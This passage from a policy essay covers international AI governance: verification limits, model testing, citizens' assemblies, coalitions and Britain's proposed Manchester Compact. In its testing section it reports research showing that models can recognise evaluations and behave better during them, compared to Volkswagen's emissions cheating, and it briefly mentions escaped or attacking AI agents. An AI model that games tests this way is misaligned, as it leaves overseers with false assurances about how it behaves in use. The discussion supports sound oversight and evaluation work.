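Most of the hardware methods target training, but finished models can also become more capable by using more computing on each question. Ansari found no full plan for governing that computing. A sensor that tells training from ordinary use would not help, because it would classify the risky activity as ordinary use. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model answering customers from the same model working for weeks on a cyberattack. They could hardly do that without seeing what people asked it, which would expose private conversations and business secrets as well as the model.

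Computing thresholds can also miss small specialised models. A model that designs proteins or viruses may need far less computing than a general one. The American executive order of October 2023 therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. At the speeds used above, 300 chips would pass 10^23 operations in about ten days. Lowering the threshold for every kind of model would catch such systems, but also much harmless university and business work.

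Checks on data centres also miss AI that runs on small devices. The *Verification for International AI Governance* study expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. To learn how a drone chooses its targets, an inspector would have to examine the drone's software, which few armies would allow.

The number of operations is also a poor guide to danger. Two models trained with 10^26 operations can differ greatly in what they have learned, whose instructions they follow and how they respond to a request for help with a weapon. Baker and colleagues note more generally that inspectors may prove that a company followed a technical rule without showing that the rule achieved its purpose.

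### Testing the models

Somebody has to test the models themselves. Testers can try to get a model to plan a cyberattack or explain how to make a pathogen, and if they succeed, they have proved that the danger exists. Hashes can show that the company later released the same model that was tested. The test could run on a protected computer, so that foreign inspectors learn the score without getting a copy of the model.

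Finding no dangerous behaviour proves much less than finding some. If testers see none in 3,000 tries, they can be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. A model that answers a million similar requests a day could still misbehave nearly 1,000 times. Testers may also miss an ability that a more skilful user finds later.

This reasoning works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models recognise tests more often. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, even a million clean results may be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

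Car regulators have had a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may learn in training to recognise tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it, so its developer could honestly but wrongly assure inspectors that the results were sound.

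Testers can make their tests more realistic, or look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method is yet reliable enough to support a treaty by itself. American researchers exposed the Volkswagen cars by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back. The equivalent for AI is to study records of real use and incident reports. This evidence becomes available only after people start using the model, so it is better for catching faults that first cause minor harm than for preventing a single disaster.

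## Who should decide, and could citizens' assemblies help?

Somebody has to set the limits that inspectors check companies against, and where to set them is partly a question of values. Scientists may be able to estimate the risk from a new system, but they have no special authority to say how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress. So far a few company heads and the American and Chinese governments have made most of the important choices, although the consequences could affect everyone.

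Giving every state a vote would spread this power more widely, but it would represent people rather badly. India, with about 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. Many of the governments that vote have never won a free election. Negotiations among all states can also take years.

Ovadya (2023) wants ordinary people to decide some of these questions. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, he warns that a few companies or authoritarian governments might control very powerful AI, or that everyone might have it with no guardrails. To help avoid both outcomes, he proposes citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. His AI & Democracy Foundation now works with governments and AI companies on such assemblies.

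### From the lottery to the recommendation

The United Nations could ask a citizens' assembly whether developers should be free to publish models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ovadya discusses a dilemma of this kind, in which open publication helps researchers but nobody can take a model back once it is public.

The organisers would first need members from around the world. For a climate assembly in 2021, an algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, and local organisations recruited candidates near each one. Its organisers then chose members from this pool to match the world's population by age, gender, education and views on climate change, as the Carnegie Endowment describes. If an assembly of 100 also matched the population by country, it would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans.

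An assembly this small can settle a question with much confidence only if opinion is lopsided. If the world were evenly divided on a proposal, at least 55 of 100 people chosen at random would still back it about 18% of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least 55% backing it would be about 0.1%.

Members would then spend perhaps 40 hours or more on the question, and would get pay and help with childcare so that poorer people could take part. They would read briefing papers and question experts who disagree, such as a biosecurity specialist who wants a ban and a researcher who depends on open models. Trained facilitators would run small-group discussions and try to keep confident speakers from dominating. At the end, members could vote yes or no, choose among several policies or write their own.

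The effect of an assembly's recommendation depends on what the body receiving it promised beforehand. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes six levels of commitment, based partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The table applies them to a different decision, whether a company may exceed an agreed ceiling on AI capability.

| Level | What the company has promised |
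|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it decides alone |
| 1 | To hear the assembly's advice |
| 2 | To adopt the assembly's rule unless it vetoes or amends it under criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | To obey the assembly's decision if this is legal and technically possible |
| 4 | To call a binding assembly automatically whenever a model approaches the ceiling |
| 5 | To let assemblies and other democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold assemblies |

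Higher levels are not always better. A company that bound itself to a badly informed or unrepresentative assembly could end up with a worse rule than its own staff would have written.

### Is this quicker than a treaty?

Ovadya suggests convening assemblies every month or quarter and choosing the exact question shortly before each one, which would avoid the usual delay in setting one up. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* adds that assemblies can work in any jurisdiction. A company with users in fifty countries could therefore consult people from all fifty without waiting for their governments to negotiate.

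An assembly can produce a text sooner than a treaty conference. The 2021 assembly met for eleven weeks, while the fastest of the treaties compared earlier took about four years from proposal to entry into force. But states would still have to consent before an assembly's recommendation became international law, and unwilling ones could delay it just as they delay treaties. An assembly saves the most time when a single company or regulator can act on its recommendation.

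Good assemblies are not especially fast either. DemNext, an organisation that promotes them, counts more than 1,000 worldwide in its *New Paper* but calls them slow, expensive and hard to expand. They would also be a poor way to handle an escaped AI agent. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that they are much better suited to setting collective goals and acceptable levels of risk than to handling urgent technical incidents. An assembly could decide in advance when a company must shut down an agent, and officials could apply that rule during an incident.

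### What the trials achieved

Several companies and civil society groups have tried parts of this. The political theorist Landemore reviews many of the company trials in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, and Meta publishes a list of its own forums.

| Trial | Participants | Method | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people from around the world | 68 hours online over 11 weeks | Members presented a declaration at the UN climate summit; little visible effect on the negotiations |
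| Meta forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Online small groups | Meta credits it with a role in adding an automatic muting tool |
| Meta forum on AI chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | A weekend of online discussion, with surveys before and after | Advice to Meta |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Participants proposed and rated principles for a model | Anthropic trained a research model on them and later used one clause in a public model |
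| Meta forum on AI agents, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Online small groups, with surveys before and after | Advice to Meta |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | Online small groups and expert panels | Advice to six companies, including Meta and Microsoft |
| Global Citizens' Assembly on food and climate, 2026 | 105 people from about 60 countries | 42 hours online in 14 sessions | 22 recommendations that bind nobody |

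The trials on AI were less international than their lists of countries suggest. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 forum consisted of four separate national deliberations. Brazilians and Germans answered the same questions but did not have to reach an agreement with each other, which is the hard part of making global rules.

The Industry-Wide Forum was probably the closest thing to a transnational assembly on AI in 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred AI agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if people had to approve an action before the agent completed it. The lab planned a further round for 2026 with more companies. Advocates were still asking for a truly global assembly on AI in the summer of 2026. That July, as the UN's Global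 Dialogue was opening in Geneva, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) called for cross-border public deliberation to feed into international talks.

Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence that public input can change a model. In some areas, the research model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers than the standard one. Anthropic published a new constitution for its models in January 2026, but a small internal team had written it, with input from the model and some outside experts. Landemore, who also advised a similar OpenAI programme, complains that neither company followed up its trials on the scale it could afford.

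Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums on AI and Anthropic's experiment at level 1. Two of the researchers worked at Meta, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain the low rating. The researchers give level 4 to the Oversight Board's rulings on individual Facebook posts because Meta must obey them, but the board's members are not a representative sample of any population.

### Who sets the question and who explains it

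The sponsor of a citizens' assembly can influence the result by choosing the question. Meta asked its 2024 forum how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" for users. Participants could ask for safeguards, but the question assumed that such agents should exist. An assembly that is asked how fast AI should advance might likewise never discuss whether some systems should be built.

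One remedy is for someone other than the sponsor to choose the question. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a small citizens' council sets the agenda and larger assemblies then deliberate on it. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* suggests this as a possible model. This approach would cost more, and a company might refuse to pay for an assembly that could ask whether its main product should be banned.

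Experts can influence members too. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that members of the 2021 assembly often treated facilitators as teachers and expert testimony as the most important source of knowledge. Experts recorded their talks in advance, so members had little chance to question them. Members rarely challenged economic growth or doubted climate change, and Curato and colleagues suggest the experts' role as one possible reason. Curato chaired an advisory committee for the assembly, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

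In Meta's forums, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 50% to 54% in the United States in 2023, and from 77% to 89% in Nigeria in 2024. This may be because they learned about useful products, or because the briefing was too favourable. A control group can show that the forum changed people's minds, but it cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion.

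The same doubt applies to the 2026 food assembly. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), written by one of the assembly's organisers, reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming moved by 29 percentage points during the deliberations. All 22 recommendations passed with at least 85% support. That is far too high to be explained by who happened to be selected, but if the briefing was one-sided, it would probably have persuaded a different 105 people too.

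Balancing the experts would be harder for AI than for climate change, because AI researchers disagree about how great the danger is. An assembly that heard mostly from people who expect human extinction would probably recommend different rules from one that heard mostly from people who consider this a fantasy. Organisers could let each side choose its own witnesses and let assembly members call others. They could also hold two assemblies with different briefing teams, and trust the result more if both agreed.

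### Equal seats in unequal conditions

The 2021 assembly also had practical problems that rich organisers might overlook. Nearly two thirds of members needed a translator, and some translators shortened long personal stories to a sentence or added opinions of their own. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator and an internet connection, then rode back to work a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Every member received $600, which some had to spend on equipment or a safe place to connect.

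AI could make translation cheaper and help facilitators run many groups at once. Landemore would go further and have companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Slower stages would follow, first live online discussions and then national assemblies leading to a global one. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. The outputs of the models summarising their answers also tend to reflect more secular or individualist views than most people hold, and the models belong to the companies that the rules are meant to restrain. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

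### Would anyone obey?

Ireland's experience suggests that a promise to respond to a citizens' assembly can matter a great deal. When the Irish parliament set up an assembly in 2016, it required the government to respond to each recommendation. The assembly recommended allowing abortion, which the constitution then banned in nearly all cases. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

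A global assembly would have no world parliament or referendum to act on its advice. Landemore compares its likely influence to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which activists and governments cite against states that violate it. The comparison suggests that progress could be slow, since the UN adopted the declaration in 1948 and the two main treaties that turned it into law did not enter into force until 1976.

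She also proposes that states refusing to take part should lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. This might persuade many countries, but it is unlikely to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips. China might let its citizens take part, as it did in the 2021 assembly. Ovadya thinks China could accept such processes if it controlled how they were broadcast at home. But then Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their government, and people in China might never hear about a result the government disliked.

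Ovadya presents assemblies as an addition to diplomacy, and they make more sense in that role. If Americans and Chinese in the same assembly agreed on a limit, negotiators would have a proposal that came from neither government. Politicians who already wanted a deal could cite it to deflect criticism.

Companies may be easier to bind than states. The AI & Democracy Foundation hopes to help them make irrevocable commitments to involve the public in certain high-stakes decisions. A company could write such a commitment into its charter and give an outside body the right to enforce it. No company in the trials had done this, and one that feared falling behind its rivals would have a strong reason not to.

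Until they do, assemblies may help companies look accountable without giving anyone power over those companies. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises proposals that use democratic tools to give AI legitimacy without real accountability. Ovadya and colleagues reply that their levels help outsiders see when a company claims to be more democratic than it is. The levels help only if journalists and regulators ask which one a company has reached, since a company that advertises "public input" is unlikely to mention that the input was only advice.

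Others would leave these decisions to elected governments, because voters can remove a government but not the members of an assembly. Ovadya and colleagues agree that governments are crucial, but argue that companies know more and can act sooner, and that AI affects people who cannot vote in the country where a company is based. The last point is a good reason to consult those people, but a weaker reason to let an assembly overrule an elected parliament.

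### Countries without an AI industry

Most governments have no advanced AI company to regulate. They ask for seats in the forums where others make the rules, the expertise to take part effectively, and a share of AI's benefits.

Countries without leading AI developers have a case for a seat in negotiations because a disaster would harm them too. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. An AI agreement could give countries without leading developers a voice through a double majority like the Montreal Protocol's, requiring support from most of them and most of the states that host those developers. Either group could then block a rule, but no single country could.

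A government gains much less from a seat in a negotiation if it cannot judge what it is voting on. Shared testing centres and training would help, and would make it harder for powerful states to control a negotiation by being the only ones who understand it. The gap in equipment is large. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

Benefits such as cheap access to models may be the easiest for AI powers to offer, because sharing them doesn't require giving up control. But a country that accepts access instead of a say in decisions can later lose that access, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable did. For poor countries, the most valuable deal would probably combine access with a say in the conditions for withdrawing it.

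Citizens' assemblies would do more for the people of poorer countries than for their governments. About five sixths of the members of a randomly chosen global assembly would come from outside the high-income countries, but smaller countries could easily be left out. An assembly of 100 would have a roughly even chance of including nobody from Kenya, and would include someone from Tuvalu about once in 8,000 draws. Organisers can correct for this, and the 2026 assembly slightly favoured the Global South and vulnerable places.

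A global assembly might disappoint supporters who expect it to slow AI down. Landemore expects Western participants to emphasise privacy and caution, and people in Africa and India to care more about development and about controlling their own data. The Nigerians in Meta's forum were far more positive about AI than the Americans. A representative assembly might spend more time on access to AI than on superintelligence.

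### What people say they want

Surveys find broad support for regulation. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study published in 2025, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% said that AI needed regulation and 76% wanted international laws. Most respondents shared Ovadya's view that the rules should apply across borders. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% of American adults favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

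The Gallup question is more informative than most because it mentions that AI development might be slower. But it doesn't specify how much slower, or cover whether respondents would accept a limit if China did not. Someone who supports "regulation" could want anything from labels on AI-generated pictures to a ban on superintelligence. A citizens' assembly could present people with these choices and give them time to think. This would be especially useful for the 2025 superintelligence statement, under which lifting a ban would depend partly on public support.

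People can want AI regulated without trusting politicians to write the rules. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input on technology, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and about 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The respondents were not a representative sample of each country.

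## Could a smaller group of states begin without the rest?

A body open to every state would give countries without an AI industry a seat, but unwilling members could delay or weaken its rules. States that already agree could instead start on their own and let others join later. They would move faster because they share a purpose and no outsider can veto their decisions. But their rules would cover fewer developers, and countries that had no part in writing those rules might see little reason to respect them.

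Earlier coalitions suggest that the choice of founding members matters a great deal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports, began in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device. Its seven founding governments included the United States and the Soviet Union. The group now has 48 members, including China.

The landmine treaty gained far more members without the United States, China or Russia, but their absence eventually weakened it. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw because they did not want to give up a weapon that a threatening neighbour still had. An AI coalition could lose members in the same way if it asked them to hold back while outsiders went ahead. It would be safer to start with duties such as sharing warnings, which leave members no weaker than outsiders.

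PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Such a coalition would include most of the leading developers from the start, but it would also give the country with the most to lose from strict rules the largest part in writing them. China might respond by forming its own group. Chan and Alden, of the London think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt the AI industry's supply chains.

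### How a coalition could draw others in

A coalition's strongest attraction for companies is its market. Suppose a developer earns 100 points a year worldwide, 30 of them in coalition countries. It would accept a required safety test that costs 2 points, because leaving would cost it 30. A requirement to slow its research could cost far more, because customers everywhere might switch to rivals that ignore the rule. The developer would still comply if it lost 20 points this way, but it would leave if it lost 40. With a smaller coalition that accounted for only 10 points, it would leave over any rule that cost more than 10.

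A coalition should therefore begin with duties that cost developers little and add more expensive ones as it grows. It also has to consider that hospitals and businesses in member countries would lose a useful model if a developer withdrew. Companies inside the coalition could also avoid its duties by moving work outside it. Google, for example, could move a research project from London to California without moving Google DeepMind itself.

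The American government might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. A coalition that relied on American chips would have to take such a threat seriously.

Shared testing could attract both companies and governments. If ten countries each required their own two-week test, one after another, a developer would wait twenty weeks to sell in all of them, but only two if they accepted one another's results. Medicines regulators in Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland have a similar arrangement. Since 2007 they have divided up the work of assessing some new drugs, though each country still makes its own decision, and Britain joined them after leaving the EU. Governments without expert testers would gain even more from sharing AI tests, because they could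 hardly do them alone.

Incident reports are useful even if no developer cooperates, because the victims of an attack can compare what they saw. In 2026, AI agents targeted government sites in Australia and Canada. If officials in the two countries had exchanged records of suspicious traffic, they might have noticed common patterns without waiting for a company to admit involvement. Each new member would add records, giving other countries more reason to join. Officials would learn nothing from the exchange about models that had not yet been used outside the laboratory.

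### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan lies between a small coalition and a universal body. It wants the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham set out the plan at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called Britain an "honest broker" because of its expertise and its relationships with the EU, the United States and China. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports his view that governments must make the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies.

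On 30 November, after receiving the AI Security Institute's warning about losing control of AI, Burnham called for agreement on four "guardrails". The table paraphrases them from the Prime Minister's Office statement and compares each with something states or companies have already accepted.

| Guardrail | Closest existing duty or promise | What negotiators still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Companies' promise in Seoul to hold back models whose risks they cannot control | Whose wishes count, and what happens if a developer cannot show that it has control |
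| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Incident reports under the EU's AI Act | Which incidents count, who receives the reports and how soon |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Outside auditors under the White House Accord | Who chooses the experts, and what they may see and publish |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | The duty under the Biological Weapons Convention to stop people making such weapons | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether developers may still publish models for anyone to download |

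The guardrails on reporting and independent checks would be the easiest to turn into duties. The compact calls for developers to be "quick to report incidents" but sets no deadline. A duty could be more precise. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, which was still before parliament in early December, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

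The first guardrail is much harder because nobody knows how to ensure that a model always does what its developers intend, as the institute admits in its letter. A state that took the guardrail literally would have to stop its companies from developing advanced models until someone found out how. Most states would probably read it as an aim.

The fourth could divide Britain from China, whose developers publish the best open models, which anyone can download. At a G20 meeting in September, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called openness an inherent part of AI's development and a way to narrow the digital divide, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. A guardrail that restricted open models would conflict with Chinese policy, while one that allowed them without conditions would do little to limit anyone's access.

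Britain has not said whether the compact would be legally binding, which systems it would cover or what would happen to a state that broke it. It has not named a body to run the compact or said whether countries outside the G20 could join.

### What Britain is offering

Burnham is offering other countries the AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise. This is probably the most valuable thing Britain can bring to the negotiation, because few governments can test an advanced model themselves. The latest British budget also put £500 million into projects that include testing advanced AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

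This offer depends partly on American companies, because the institute needs their cooperation to test models before release. If the companies stopped cooperating, whether by choice or because the American government told them to, British experts could still study models already on the market but would learn about new dangers later. It is also unclear whether other governments would see the results of confidential tests or only get help running their own.

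The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. ABC News reports that Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at the Manchester summit eleven months later, in November 2027. If AI keeps improving at the pace METR most recently measured, models will by then be able to finish tasks about eight times as long. The institute would therefore do better to propose testing methods, and a procedure for revising them, than standards tied to what models can do today.

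The timetable could also slip. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's first four months in office give reason to expect changes. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul AI summit, is due to take over the G20 in 2028 and could continue the work, though it may have other priorities.

Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure in parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids passing a law that might conflict with the compact a year later. But it also means asking other countries to accept duties that Britain has not imposed on Google DeepMind. Several countries that pressed for limits on CFCs had already restricted them at home, which showed that they were serious and that the restrictions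 were bearable. A short British law on incident reports could show the same for the compact and leave other questions for later.

### Why the G20 is a hard test

The G20 cannot force a member to do anything. Its statements usually require consensus, so Britain needs the United States, China and Russia to accept the same text. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead but needs American and Chinese support.

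American opposition to global governance has already influenced the G20's work. At a meeting in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, ministers agreed on an innovation statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six themes, which include workforce training, supply chains and intellectual property. None is about safety. The G20 text also calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions. Britain joined that consensus, so other governments can cite it against Burnham in Manchester.

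One of the six themes does concern technical standards for AI, which gives the British institute an opening. Canada might also support Britain, since it argued before the meeting for balancing innovation with public trust and safety (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Stan adds that governments cite the G20's wording when they make rules at home, so even a non-binding statement can have some effect.

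States should find it fairly easy to agree on a statement about human control. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit* shows that the Johannesburg declaration of November 2025 already mentioned safety and "appropriate human oversight", although the United States boycotted that summit. Xi has since called for keeping AI under human control, and Trump has said he favours "minimum guardrails". The Manchester Compact will add little if it only repeats such phrases. It would be a real advance if it included a reporting deadline, a list of reportable incidents, or a right for named experts to examine models.

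Disputes over other issues could block even a modest text. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that in the same week as the innovation statement, China accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt. In 2022 and 2023 the ministers repeatedly failed to issue joint statements because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia has no leading AI developer, but it can refuse to agree, and Britain is one of Ukraine's firmest supporters. Burnham did not mention Russia when he listed the relationships that he said make Britain an honest broker.

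The G20 has strengthened an international body under a British chair before. In London in April 2009, its leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, an informal group the G7 had founded ten years earlier, into the Financial Stability Board and added the G20 countries that were not yet members. The board is not based on a treaty, but it coordinates financial regulators and reviews how members apply agreed standards. In 2009, however, banks had just failed around the world, and both the American and Chinese governments wanted action. In 2026, the United States was asking the G20 not to create any new bodies for AI.

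If the G20 cannot agree, Britain could invite willing members to sign the compact separately. There is a precedent in the 2021 climate summit that Britain hosted in Glasgow, where more than 100 countries joined a pledge to cut methane emissions, although China, India and Russia stayed out. Members of a separate compact could still organise shared testing and incident reports, but they could not slow the leading developers unless the United States joined. Britain may also have to choose how openly to prepare this fallback. A credible fallback would make it harder for one member to hold up the rest, but it might persuade the Trump administration that Britain was building the kind of institution it opposes.

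### An agency begun by willing states

Others would turn the coalition into a permanent organisation. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), published by the National University of Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman is a legal scholar at the university and Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI.

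The proposed agency would maintain a body of evidence about AI, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build expertise, and give them a trusted place to share information about serious risks. It would not license every model. It could build on the existing network of AI institutes. A coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could start it, and others would join over time.

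Chesterman and Hall suggest Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries that could build momentum. They think the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. None of the countries they name is in Africa or Latin America, which is awkward for an agency meant to represent the world. Chesterman and Hall want the agency's work to reach poorer countries, but people there may doubt this if the founders have already chosen its staff and priorities.

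They also see the problem as mainly "public-private", because every government is dealing with technology that companies developed with little public oversight. They disagree with the common view that rivalry between China and the West is the main obstacle. The Medicare intrusion fits the public-private description well, since Australia would have depended on OpenAI to report it even if the United States and China had been on good terms.

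The description fits other events less well. The American government, not Anthropic, decided to cut off foreign access to Fable, and it opposes international rules that would bind American companies. A coalition without the United States would therefore be dealing with private companies backed by a powerful state. Chesterman and Hall are right that governments have a common interest in knowing what companies are doing, but the Trump administration can pursue that interest through its own auditors and testers, without sharing any of the information with an international agency.

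### Leicht's case against building in advance

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that work on international institutions should mostly give way to preparation for crises. The essay is undated, but Leicht probably wrote it in the spring of 2025, because it treats the near-closure of the American AI safety institute as recent and does not mention that the Trump administration dropped Biden's chip rule that May.

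The essay's main claim is that preventive agreements lack supporters with both the power and the will to make them work. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, so it has little to gain from a treaty. Countries that join a Chinese-led effort risk losing American chips and models. Middle powers (influential countries that are not superpowers) know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain. American or Chinese officials may also see their proposals as an attempt to catch up.

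Leicht also expects governments to change their minds about AI during any long negotiation. Talks may shift from copyright and deepfakes to national security, and senior politicians will then reopen bargains that junior officials made for other reasons. The EU's AI Act nearly failed in this way when AI became politically important before the law was finished.

Leicht still expects leaders to make many narrow international agreements, quickly and under pressure, each in response to a particular shock, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. Leicht therefore recommends that advocates spread knowledge of AI among middle powers and write short proposals that politicians can adopt in parts. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the Chatham House paper that predicts serious governance only after a crisis, similarly recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty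 frameworks and lists of unacceptable risks that states agree on beforehand.

Much of what happened by late 2026 fits Leicht's argument. The United States preferred direct talks with China to a wider agreement, and Britain's shifting position on AI safety is the sort of change Leicht expected would disrupt negotiations.

The claim about middle powers has held up less well. Britain's institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, and the declaration on human control that Finland and Norway led in September shows that other middle powers care about AI. But these countries still have little power over the leading companies, so the evidence weakens only part of the argument.

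The incident channel between the United States and China is harder to classify. It is narrow and followed several incidents, as Leicht would expect, but the two governments agreed to it before any catastrophe and partly to prevent one. Burnham's plan is similar. He announced it in September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, and pushed harder for it after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November. An agreement made in response to small accidents can also prevent larger ones.

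Leicht's favourite example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, also gives a reason to build institutions early. The deal dealt with one danger from one country, and won the support of China and Russia as well as the United States. Until the United States left in 2018 and the deal ended, the parties relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check Iran's compliance. The agency had been training inspectors and developing its methods for more than fifty years. After an AI disaster, leaders could adopt an already drafted agreement within hours, but they could not produce experienced inspectors that quickly. A coalition that had already spent a few years testing models and exchanging incident reports would have at least some experienced people to send.
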